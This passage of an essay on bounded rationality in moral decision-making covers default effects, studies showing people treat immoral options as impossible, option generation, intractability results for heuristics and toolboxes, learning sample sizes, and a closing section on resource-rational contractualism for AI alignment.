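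Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. In data published in 2003, 99.9 per cent of French and Austrian citizens were potential donors, compared with 12 per cent of Germans. Gigerenzer doubts that the difference has much to do with character. People in France and Austria were donors unless they opted out, while Germans had to opt in. Most people in all three countries seem to have followed the rule "If there is a default, do nothing about it." The Netherlands, a country of 16 million, sent out 12 million letters informing people about donation, with practically no effect.

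The default has a much smaller effect on how many organs people donate. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that donation rates are 25 to 30 per cent higher in countries where people are donors unless they opt out, after accounting for other causes such as fatal road accidents. That increase could still save many lives, but it is far smaller than the eightfold difference in potential donors. It is also unclear whether someone who never thinks about donation is satisficing in Simon's original sense, since they haven't looked for an option or checked one against a standard.

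The philosopher Henry Richardson objects that satisficing is "not good enough" and that people can do better. Gigerenzer replies that this wrongly assumes more calculation leads to better results. The investment example supports his reply, but only where people agree on what counts as a better result. Heuristics can't settle what counts as better. Gigerenzer notes that imitating one's peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities, and says the theory doesn't prescribe moral goals. He had already written in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008) that heuristics explain behaviour and "are not normative ideals".

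Gigerenzer also takes up a worry from the philosopher David Matheson's work on rationality, that if good decisions depend on people's surroundings, they are partly a matter of luck. Gigerenzer accepts this and recommends improving the surroundings, for example by making organ donation the default. But someone has to decide whether having more donors justifies presuming their consent, and a parliament that itself followed the rule of sticking with the default would leave the law unchanged.

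## How people think of options when none are listed

The fellowship committee started with a pile of applications, but someone wondering what to do about a friend's drinking has to think of some options before comparing them. *The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) points out that most research on decision-making skips this step, because the researchers supply the options. Stenseke's analysis of consequentialism skips it too, since the agent starts with a list of actions.

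A person could respond to a friend's drinking in an almost endless number of ways, yet most people can make a sensible suggestion within a minute. Psychologists who study this think people do it by ignoring most options from the start, including many immoral ones.

### Possible or impossible in a second and a half

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested whether people treat immoral acts as impossible. In one of their stories, which Phillips (2017) describes in a blog post, Josh is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants had to say whether various actions were possible for him. Some were ordinary, like hailing a taxi. Others were unlikely to work (fixing the car by banging on it), physically impossible (teleporting to the airport), immoral (sneaking onto public transport)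 or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride).

The studies used 144 of these events. Half the participants had to answer each question within 1.5 seconds, while the other half had to wait at least that long and then had no time limit.

People called ordinary acts possible whether or not they had to hurry, but they called immoral acts impossible much more often when hurried. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people called a quarter of immoral acts impossible after reflection and as many as half under time pressure. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a summary by Phillips, counts immoral and irrational acts together. It reports that people called almost 40 per cent of these acts impossible when hurried, but "rarely" did so after reflection. The exact size of the effect is therefore unclear, but it is large in both accounts.

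Careless guessing can't explain why people call more immoral acts impossible when they hurry. Suppose they call a quarter of these acts impossible when they reflect, and that hurrying makes them answer some questions with a 50/50 guess. To reach 40 per cent, they would have to guess on three questions out of five. They would then also have called about 30 per cent of the ordinary acts impossible, but they didn't.

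Another explanation is that hurried people take "possible" to mean "allowed". In everyday English, "You can't do that" often means "You mustn't." Phillips reports a similar pattern when the question was what someone "could", "might" or "may" do, but this only partly rules out the explanation, because "could" and "may" are ambiguous in the same way. Research with children is stronger evidence against it. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* cites earlier studies in which children aged three to five said that immoral acts such as stealing would require magic, about as often as they said this of breaking the laws of physics. "That would take magic" is hard to read as "That isn't allowed", though adults may think about possibility differently.

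Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect and found that it varied with how bad the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also tried stories set in a war, where killing enemy fighters can be permissible, but the setting didn't change people's answers in the way the researchers expected. This may be because people's first impressions of what is possible come from life in general and are slow to adjust to an unusual situation.

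Cushman suggests in the Harvard Gazette that the habit may help people behave well, because an act that seems impossible is less tempting. It would also save effort, because if Josh doesn't think of fare-dodging or carjacking as options, he doesn't have to work out what is wrong with them.

But these participants were told which acts to judge, so the studies can't show which ones would have occurred to them unprompted.

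### How a few options come to mind

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to happen and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose a two-stage account of how this works in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*.

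Suppose someone is deciding what to cook for a guest. From many past evenings, they have a rough idea of how good each dish is on average. In the first stage, a few dishes with high averages come to mind, such as steak, curry and risotto. This takes little effort because the person isn't calculating anything about tonight. In the second stage, they consider how well each of these dishes would suit the occasion. The guest is a vegetarian, so the cook rules out steak and picks the risotto.

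To test this, Morris and colleagues needed situations where the usual favourites were poor choices. They asked people to imagine that they had just come out of dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food they had thought of, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders.

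The analysis covered 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49 per cent did so for suitability, and a third were clearly unsuitable. The second stage worked much better. Of the foods people finally chose, 85 per cent scored above the middle for suitability and only about 3 per cent scored below it.

In another experiment, Morris and colleagues found that how much people liked a food was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it. They ran the experiment to check whether people were simply thinking of the foods they ate most often.

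In a more controlled version, participants first learned to associate each month with a number of points from 1 to 12. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and they earned more money for later letters. (The best answer is May.) The researchers told them that the earlier points were irrelevant to this task, but months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. The effect was modest. In three experiments, the odds of thinking of the month worth the most points were roughly 25 to 40 per cent higher than for the month worth the fewest. Once a month had come to mind, its old points made no clear difference to whether people chose it.

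Good options come to mind even when people are looking for bad ones. When Morris and colleagues asked which meal people would least like someone to cook for them, foods they liked kept occurring to them. A liked food was more than six times as likely to occur to these people as a disliked food was to occur to people choosing their favourite. Part of the gap could be because people like more foods than they dislike. A version that used months instead of foods avoided that problem and showed the same tendency, but the researchers describe its results as preliminary.

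The nine experiments included 3,972 people. They all relied on participants remembering what they had thought of, and none involved a moral choice. When every month lost points instead of gaining them, the size of the loss had no clear effect on which months came to mind. Past value may therefore be a weaker guide to what people think of in the many moral dilemmas that, like the trolley problem, offer only bad outcomes.

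### Two to four options out of thousands

People in these experiments typically reported considering between two and four options. There are thousands of possible dinners, so people were ignoring well over 99 per cent of them. They considered more when they had more time, but still far fewer than all of them.

Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why a short list can be worth having. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. It can instantly look up the average past value of each action. Working out how good one action would be in the current situation takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates all 1,000 actions will find the best one but has time to act only once. If it relies only on the averages, it can act 41 times. If it evaluates the five actions with the highest averages before each choice, it can act 34 times.

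The quality of those 34 choices depends on how closely past value matches present value. In one simulated case, the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Trusting the averages then gets the agent half of the best action's advantage over a typical action, while evaluating five actions gets it about three-quarters. Over the whole period, the short list is therefore worth about 26 perfect choices, compared with about 20 for trusting the averages and one for exhaustive search. In the simulations with 1,000 actions and imperfect correlations, the ideal number to consider ranged from 2 to 12.

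In the same calculation, with a correlation of 0.5, the agent usually does well, but the five actions it considers include the best of the 1,000 only about one time in seven.

The number of options doesn't by itself prevent people from answering an open-ended question, because they never try to go through them all. This is compatible with the hardness results, which are about guaranteeing the best answer. Someone who considers three plans out of a billion and picks the best of the three has solved a much smaller problem than the one Stenseke describes, and has no guarantee that their choice is close to the best of the billion.

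The simulation also makes the first stage easier than it would be for plans. A person might well have a rough opinion of a thousand familiar actions, but just thirty actions can be combined into more than a billion plans. Somebody who tried a new plan every minute for eighty years would try only about 42 million. People can't have an average for each plan, so they must think of single actions, or a few combinations they already know.

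The benefit of acting many times also disappears if the agent chooses only once. Morris and colleagues say they weren't simulating once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to university. Deciding whether to report a close colleague for fraud may be another. For important decisions with few options, they found that considering every option can work nearly as well as using a short list. Someone facing such a decision might do better to write down every option they can think of and take a week to decide.

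### Good options that never come to mind

Morris and colleagues accept that a short list drawn from past experience will sometimes leave out the best choice in unusual circumstances. The flood example shows how this can happen even if the agent compares its options correctly. Suppose the town council remembers how each action turned out on nights when it took only that action. The shelter, the medicine and the blankets come to mind because each did some good, and the radio notice doesn't because it did harm. The council compares every plan it can make from those three and correctly picks the best, which is to open the shelter and send the medicine, for 9 points. A plan that included the notice could have scored 14.

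A council that had used the shelter and the notice together in an earlier flood might remember them as a pair and think of both. Past experience is most likely to mislead people when a good plan depends on a combination they haven't tried.

A filter that removes immoral acts can cause the same kind of mistake. Smashing a stranger's car window is usually wrong, but it may be right if a baby is trapped inside on a hot day. Most people would probably think of smashing the window, because the situation brings it to mind. In the dental experiment, too, foods that suited the doctor's orders were somewhat more likely to come to mind, though how much people liked a food mattered much more. An unusual solution is easier to miss when nothing in the situation brings it to mind.

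*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* provides some evidence about unusual options in moral cases. In one of its twelve stories, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class, where one child is allergic to nuts, and just before serving it she realizes that it contains nuts. The options include serving ice cream instead, lying that the cake is nut-free, and discovering a nut-free cake in the house. When 192 people judged whether options like these were possible, hurrying again made them more likely to call the immoral ones impossible.

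Another 584 people each answered one of five versions of a question about the same actions, such as whether each action was morally acceptable or okay to do. Hurrying made no clear difference to their judgments of immoral acts, but it made them more likely to say that improbable acts were not permissible, even though finding a nut-free cake, for example, is not wrong and would solve Emily's problem.

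This suggests that people in a hurry may reject a harmless solution just because it is unlikely. The cake is an awkward example, though, because Emily can't decide to discover one. Someone who says she shouldn't do it may mean she shouldn't count on it. The participants were also given the options, so their answers show how people judge unusual options, not how often people fail to think of them.

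Hurried people also seemed to blur the difference between what is acceptable and what someone should do. For immoral acts, the average correlation between answers to the five versions was 0.83 under time pressure and 0.23 after reflection. A person who treats these questions as the same may stop looking once they find something acceptable, even if they ought to do something better.

More time won't necessarily reveal a missing option if a person's way of life keeps them from seeing it. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* makes a philosophical argument of this kind, drawing on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that people can choose only within the world they can see. People planning a free evening don't consider setting fire to parked cars, and we don't usually think this shows a lack of imagination. But someone who has never thought of a vegan diet as something they could adopt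 may overlook it in much the same way, however carefully they compare the meals they do consider.

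## Whether rules of thumb escape the problem

An agent that can't consider everything has to leave something out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between how many people the agent keeps track of and how far ahead it looks, and illustrates it with a small model of an online forum.

### A forum with five users

Two of the users are extremists, two are moderates, and the fifth, the connector, is the only link between the two pairs. Each user has a polarization score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. At each step, a user's new score is 90 per cent of a weighted average of their own score and the scores of the users they are linked to.

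At the start, a moderator may sanction any of the users, for example by suspending them briefly. A sanction lowers the user's score to 0.2 and cuts their influence on others to a tenth. But it also makes the user resentful, which raises their score at every later step, though the resentment slowly fades.

The forum loses points when scores are high and when linked users are far apart, and later steps count for less than earlier ones. A perfect result would be 0. Kanwal and colleagues compare three of the 32 possible sets of sanctions:

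| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector as well as the extremists. One who looks ten steps ahead will leave the connector alone, which is also the best of the three choices in the long run. Looking only two steps ahead therefore leaves the forum about 0.32 worse off.

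Kanwal and colleagues explain that sanctioning the connector quickly stops polarization from reaching the moderates, but that the connector's resentment then spreads through the whole network. A second cause in their equations is that the sanction reduces the connector's influence on the extremists. When the moderator sanctions only the extremists, five-sixths of the weight in each extremist's average comes from the connector, whom the moderates are pulling towards the centre. Sanctioning the connector too reduces that share to a third, so the extremists mostly influence each other.

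A moderator can also go wrong by lumping people together. If the forum's software treats the extremists and the connector as one group of troublemakers, the moderator has to sanction all three or none. The best choice is then unavailable, so the moderator loses the same 0.32 no matter how far ahead it looks. It would lose nothing if the software used three groups and kept the connector separate.

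Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some moral disagreements arise because one person has thought further ahead than the other. Two moderators, for example, might want exactly the same things for the forum and still disagree about the connector.

### The cost of following one plan

The model also counts the computation needed to plan ahead. In a simple version of its formula, each person or link takes one unit of computation to represent and another unit for every step ahead. The forum has five people and six links, so looking ten steps ahead takes 11 × 11 = 121 units. With three groups and two links between them, the same amount of computation would cover 23 steps. With two groups and one link it would cover 39, but that grouping would already have removed the moderator's best choice.

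Kanwal and colleagues sketch where moral theories fall on this trade-off, and they call the sketches caricatures. An act utilitarian considers many people and looks moderately far ahead. A deontologist saves work by ruling plans out, though the rules may exclude every plan once enough people and steps are involved. A virtue ethicist doesn't look ahead at all and relies on learned habits.

But the formula gives only the computation needed to work out how one plan would go. To keep it simple, Kanwal and colleagues leave out the worst-case computation needed to search for the best plan. This hardly matters when the moderator makes one decision about five users. If the moderator could change the sanctions at each of ten steps, there would be 32¹⁰ plans, or about a quadrillion, and each would take 121 units of computation to follow. The paper's more general definition does include the number of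 plans compared, which Kanwal and colleagues allow may stay manageable when people affect only a few others. The simple formula can't show that an agent with limited resources avoids the explosion, because it leaves out the search where the explosion would occur.

Somebody also has to choose the groups. There are 52 ways to divide five users into groups, 115,975 ways to divide ten, and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty. The model assumes that the agent already has a rule for choosing among them.

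### Why a short cut solves a different problem

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that heuristics can't explain how people perform an intractable mental task, although psychologists often suggest this when they discover that a task is intractable. A heuristic gives a different answer from the original task in at least some cases, so people who use it are performing a different task. For example, a council that always builds its plan greedily has found a quick way to get the greedy plan, which is only sometimes the best plan.

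One reply is that a good heuristic might almost never be wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that, if P ≠ NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a table could store the correct answers to those cases, and the heuristic and table together would be a fast exact method. This is true, but infinitely many errors can still be rare. A method that fails only for numbers ending in six zeros fails infinitely often, but only once in every million numbers.

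If finding the best plan is NP-hard and scoring a plan is easy, no fast heuristic can always produce a plan that differs from the best in at most two actions, unless P = NP. If one could, the agent could quickly find the best plan by scoring every plan within two actions of the heuristic's and keeping the best. With thirty actions, there are only 466 plans to score: the heuristic's own, 30 that differ from it in one action and 435 that differ in two. With a thousand actions there are 500,501, which a computer can still score quickly.

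This is compatible with the guarantees for greedy methods, which are about a plan's value. A plan can be worth nearly as much as the best one and share no actions with it. That may satisfy an agent that cares only about results, but an agent that wants to know whether it ought to break a particular promise can't learn this from a plan that is only nearly as good as the best.

A third possibility is to use many heuristics, each suited to different cases, but no fixed set of fast heuristics can produce a right answer every time, at least where plans are easy to score and P ≠ NP. The council could run ten heuristics and keep the highest-scoring plan. If at least one of the ten were right in each case, this would again be a fast exact method.

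In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues examine the suggestion that people don't carry out the difficult calculations, but only behave as if they did. This may better describe what goes on in someone's head, but it doesn't make the task easier, because a brain that reliably behaved as if it had found the best plan would itself be a fast method for finding best plans.

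In the 2010 paper, van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the description of the task until it is tractable, and then proving that it is. Settling for less than the best option may not be enough to make the task tractable. If each of a person's commitments allows two alternatives, it is easy to check whether they can keep them all, but when they can't, finding out how many they can keep is NP-hard. Checking whether they can keep some small number of them is easy.

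### Finding the right set of rules

Gigerenzer and others have a theory that seems to meet this demand. They hold that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each suited to certain environments, and don't need to find the best answer in every conceivable case. Applying the rules is easy, but Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that finding the right ones is NP-hard. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) simplified the proof and extended the result in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*.

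In their version of the problem, a situation is a list of features that are present or absent, and only some actions are satisfactory in each situation. A rule is a short series of checks with a default action at the end. A forum moderator's rule might be to remove a post if it contains a threat, otherwise to send a warning if the author has broken the forum's rules before, and otherwise to do nothing. A toolbox contains one or more such rules and another series of checks that picks which rule to use. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action.

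The task is to find a toolbox that reaches a given minimum score, with limits on the number and length of its rules. This format is less restrictive than it looks. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, checked ten heuristics listed by Gigerenzer and a colleague, including satisficing and imitating the majority, and found that eight fit the format.

Even a single rule can be hard to find. With twenty features, two possible actions and five checks, there are about 3.8 billion ways to write one. A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard, so the proof starts from Dominating Set, a known NP-hard problem. One example is deciding whether a county can protect every town with *k* fire stations, if each station covers its own town and the neighbouring ones.

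Suppose a fire in any town sets off the alarms in that town and all its neighbours. It is right to send help whenever there is a fire, and to stay put when no alarm is ringing. A dispatcher wants a rule that checks at most *k* alarms and is never wrong. Every possible fire must then set off at least one of the alarms the rule checks, so such a rule exists exactly when *k* fire stations could cover the county, with each station covering its own town and that town's neighbours.

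The dispatcher wanted to be right every time, but Rich and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard for any minimum score above zero. Even a minimum of 10 per cent can be demanding, because nine situations out of ten may have no satisfactory action, and a toolbox then has to be right in all the rest. The problem also stays hard when there are only two actions and exactly one is right each time, provided the minimum is above one half. Always taking whichever action is right more often is enough to be right at least half the time.

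A good toolbox can be hard to find even when we know one exists. Adjusting a good toolbox as the world changes is also hard, even if only one feature, situation or action changes at a time. If each adjustment were easy, someone could solve the original problem for any world by starting with an almost empty one and adding one piece at a time, adjusting the toolbox at each step.

Rich and colleagues stress that people may well have good toolboxes, but they object that "evolution did it" doesn't explain how people got them. A fair coin can land tails a hundred times in a row, but anyone who saw this happen would look for a better explanation than luck. They also point out that the reason a rule works doesn't make the rule easy to discover. Betting on the more famous tennis player works because more famous players tend to win, but that fact doesn't lead anyone to pick fame out of the thousands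 of things they could have noticed about the players.

### When rough probabilities are hard to get

Many rules of thumb tell people to act on a rough idea of what is likely to happen. Stenseke uses a version of the trolley problem to examine how hard it is to form that idea. The example is a network of eight yes-or-no facts: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are working at the station, whether they are stressed, whether there is a runaway trolley, whether someone pulls the lever, whether the trolley is heading for the people on the first track, and whether it is heading for the people on the second. The probability of each fact depends only on the facts that directly affect it.

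A network saves a lot of numbers. Eight yes-or-no facts have 256 combinations, so a complete table would need 255 probabilities, with the last one following from the rest. Stenseke's network needs 22. (It should really have 26, because the formula leaves out the links from the runaway trolley to the two possible collisions, which then depend only on the lever.)

Computing an answer from the network can still take a long time. The most direct way to work out how likely a collision is on a public holiday is to add up the probabilities of all 64 combinations of the other six facts. With fifty facts in the network, there would be about 281 trillion combinations. Stenseke cites proofs that finding either the exact probability or an approximation is NP-hard for networks in general.

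The second result is harder to believe, because a rough estimate seems easy to produce. Suppose that each of thirty switches is equally likely to be on or off, and that an alarm sounds only if they meet a long list of conditions of the kind found in 3-SAT. Someone who hears the alarm asks how likely it is that the first switch is on. A method that could be wrong by up to 49 percentage points would be useless for most purposes, but it would be good enough to solve 3-SAT. If its estimate is above 50 per cent, the true probability can't be zero, so at least one setting that triggers the alarm has the first switch on. If the estimate is 50 per cent or less, the true probability can't be 100 per cent, so at least one setting that triggers the alarm has the switch off.

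The person can therefore fix the switches one at a time, much as an agent can build a best plan from yes-or-no answers. The person then checks whether the complete setting meets the conditions. If it doesn't, no other setting would meet them either.

This is hard because the evidence is so unlikely. If the person could ignore the alarm, they could simulate the network 10,000 times and count the results, which would almost always give a probability to within two percentage points. To take the alarm into account, they must throw away every simulation in which it doesn't sound, and it may sound in only one out of a billion.

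Some networks are much easier. If the facts form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Yes-or-no facts take roughly four steps each, so a chain of fifty takes about 200. Networks that branch like a tree and have few loops are also manageable. Approximate answers become tractable if the network contains no probabilities close to zero.

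Stenseke warns that the causes of real events may not be arranged so conveniently. The last condition seems particularly awkward for ethics, because runaway trolleys, reactor accidents and fatal drug reactions all have probabilities close to zero, yet they are among the things people most want a careful agent to anticipate.

### How many examples a learner needs

An agent may not have to calculate anything if experience has taught it what to do. Stenseke objects that quick moral intuitions seem cheap only to someone who ignores what it took to acquire them. A standard formula from the theory of machine learning gives an idea of the price:

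*n* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

Here *n* is the number of examples, |*H*| is the number of rules the learner considers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner accepts an error rate of up to ε on new cases, and a chance of δ of exceeding that rate. The examples are a random sample with correct labels, and the learner picks any rule that fits them all.

A bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε, has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting *n* random examples, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). With |*H*| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*n*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *n* gives the formula.

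Suppose the learner sorts acts into permissible and impermissible by ten yes-or-no features, and that ε and δ are both 0.05. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of act. A rule can classify each kind either way, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. The formula gives 14,256 examples. With twenty features, it gives about 14.5 million.

These numbers of examples are always enough, but fewer may be sufficient. If the 1,024 kinds of act were equally common, about 3,100 random examples would typically leave only 5 per cent of them unseen. Still, a learner who is open to every possible rule can learn about a kind of act only by seeing an example of it, so the number of examples needed doubles with each extra feature.

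A learner that considers fewer rules needs far fewer examples. Suppose it assumes that an act is impermissible if it has any of certain bad features, and only has to find out which features those are. With twenty features, there are about a million such rules, and 338 examples are enough. The learner can also find the rule easily, by listing all twenty features as bad and then crossing off any that appears in a permissible act.

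But a rule like this allows no exceptions. If the examples include someone who permissibly lied to a murderer about where a victim was hiding, the learner will cross deceit off the list.

Rules of the form "impermissible if it has all of these features, or all of those" allow more subtlety. Each feature may count by being present or by being absent. With twenty features, 939 examples contain enough information to identify a good rule of this kind, but Stenseke cites a proof that finding one is intractable in general.

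The learner can avoid this explosion by writing the rule in a different form. "(A and B) or (C and D)" means the same as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", and rules written in the second form are easy to find. But there are more possible rules of that form, so by the formula the learner needs about 11,000 examples, twelve times as many as with the first form.

Some restriction on the rules is unavoidable. Stenseke gives the example of forecasting sun or rain for three days. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every forecasting method is wrong half the time on average. Methods do better in practice because real weather has patterns, and a forecaster can assume some of them in advance. A moral learner has to make assumptions too, and Stenseke thinks justifying them is a greater difficulty than the amount of computation. For example, assuming that deceit is either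 always wrong or never wrong favors one side of a moral dispute before the learner has seen any examples.

### Who does the searching

Defenders of rules of thumb can reply that no one person has to do all this work. A diagram in *the roots of rationality* arranges the ways behaviour adapts to its surroundings, from the thinking one person does in seconds to genetic changes over millions of years, and includes learning, childhood development, markets and culture. If a million people each remembered fifteen cases and pooled them, they would have more than the 14.5 million examples needed for twenty features. Mill's almanac depends on something like this, and so does training a machine once and then copying it.

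Sharing the work helps a great deal with problems of moderate size but, like a faster computer, it can't keep up with exponential growth for long. If ten billion people each checked a new combination every second for a million years, they would try all the combinations of only about 78 yes-or-no choices.

Evolution and culture mostly keep what works and change it a little, rather than trying combinations blindly. Rich and colleagues argue that this process can get stuck, because a small change in the surroundings may call for a completely different toolbox that no series of small improvements leads to. Stenseke adds that a convention may survive only because nobody gains by being the first to abandon it. The survival of a moral rule is therefore some evidence that a society can live with it, but much weaker evidence that it is the best rule the society could have had.

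A more promising argument is that the real world is nothing like the hardest cases. The dispatcher's problem is hard only because someone could lay out the towns to match any instance of Dominating Set. Kidney exchange is also NP-hard, but programmes routinely solve it because compatibility follows patterns. Rich and colleagues accept that their results may depend on features that seldom occur together. They ask defenders of the toolbox theory to identify which features of real environments make good rules easy to find, and to prove that those features have this effect.

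Checking an existing rule is much easier than finding one. For a single rule, the formula gives 60 examples, whether acts have ten features or ten thousand. If the rule agrees with the correct verdict in 60 randomly chosen cases, its users can be about 95 per cent confident that it is wrong less than one time in twenty. But someone has to know the correct verdicts, and people may disagree about those for the same reasons they disagree about the rule.

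### Approximating what people would agree to

One proposed way around that disagreement is to make agreement the standard. Contractualists hold that principles are justified if the people they affect could accept them after a fair discussion. Nobody can hold such a discussion before every decision, so in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate its result with less demanding methods, and choose among them by weighing accuracy against the time and computation they take.

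A forum's moderating system, for example, might apply a published rule to ordinary insults. For an unusual case, it could work out what the users involved would probably accept. If a dispute threatened to split the forum, it could ask the members and wait for them to decide.

This approach gives rules of thumb a clear purpose that we can judge them by. It also makes the search less demanding, at least in principle. If the members were negotiating over twenty yes-or-no clauses, there would be more than a million possible agreements, but they would need only one that everybody could accept. That may still be hard to find if their demands conflict in complicated ways, since each person's demands are like a set of commitments that the agreement has to satisfy.

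Levine and colleagues' method also needs a way to measure how accurate a short cut is, and the only direct test is to compare it with the discussion it replaces. The forum could pick 60 past disputes at random, have members discuss each one properly, and count how often the published rule would have given the same result. A rule that wrongly silenced one user in a thousand would show no errors in this test about 94 per cent of the time, so the forum would also need to let users appeal.
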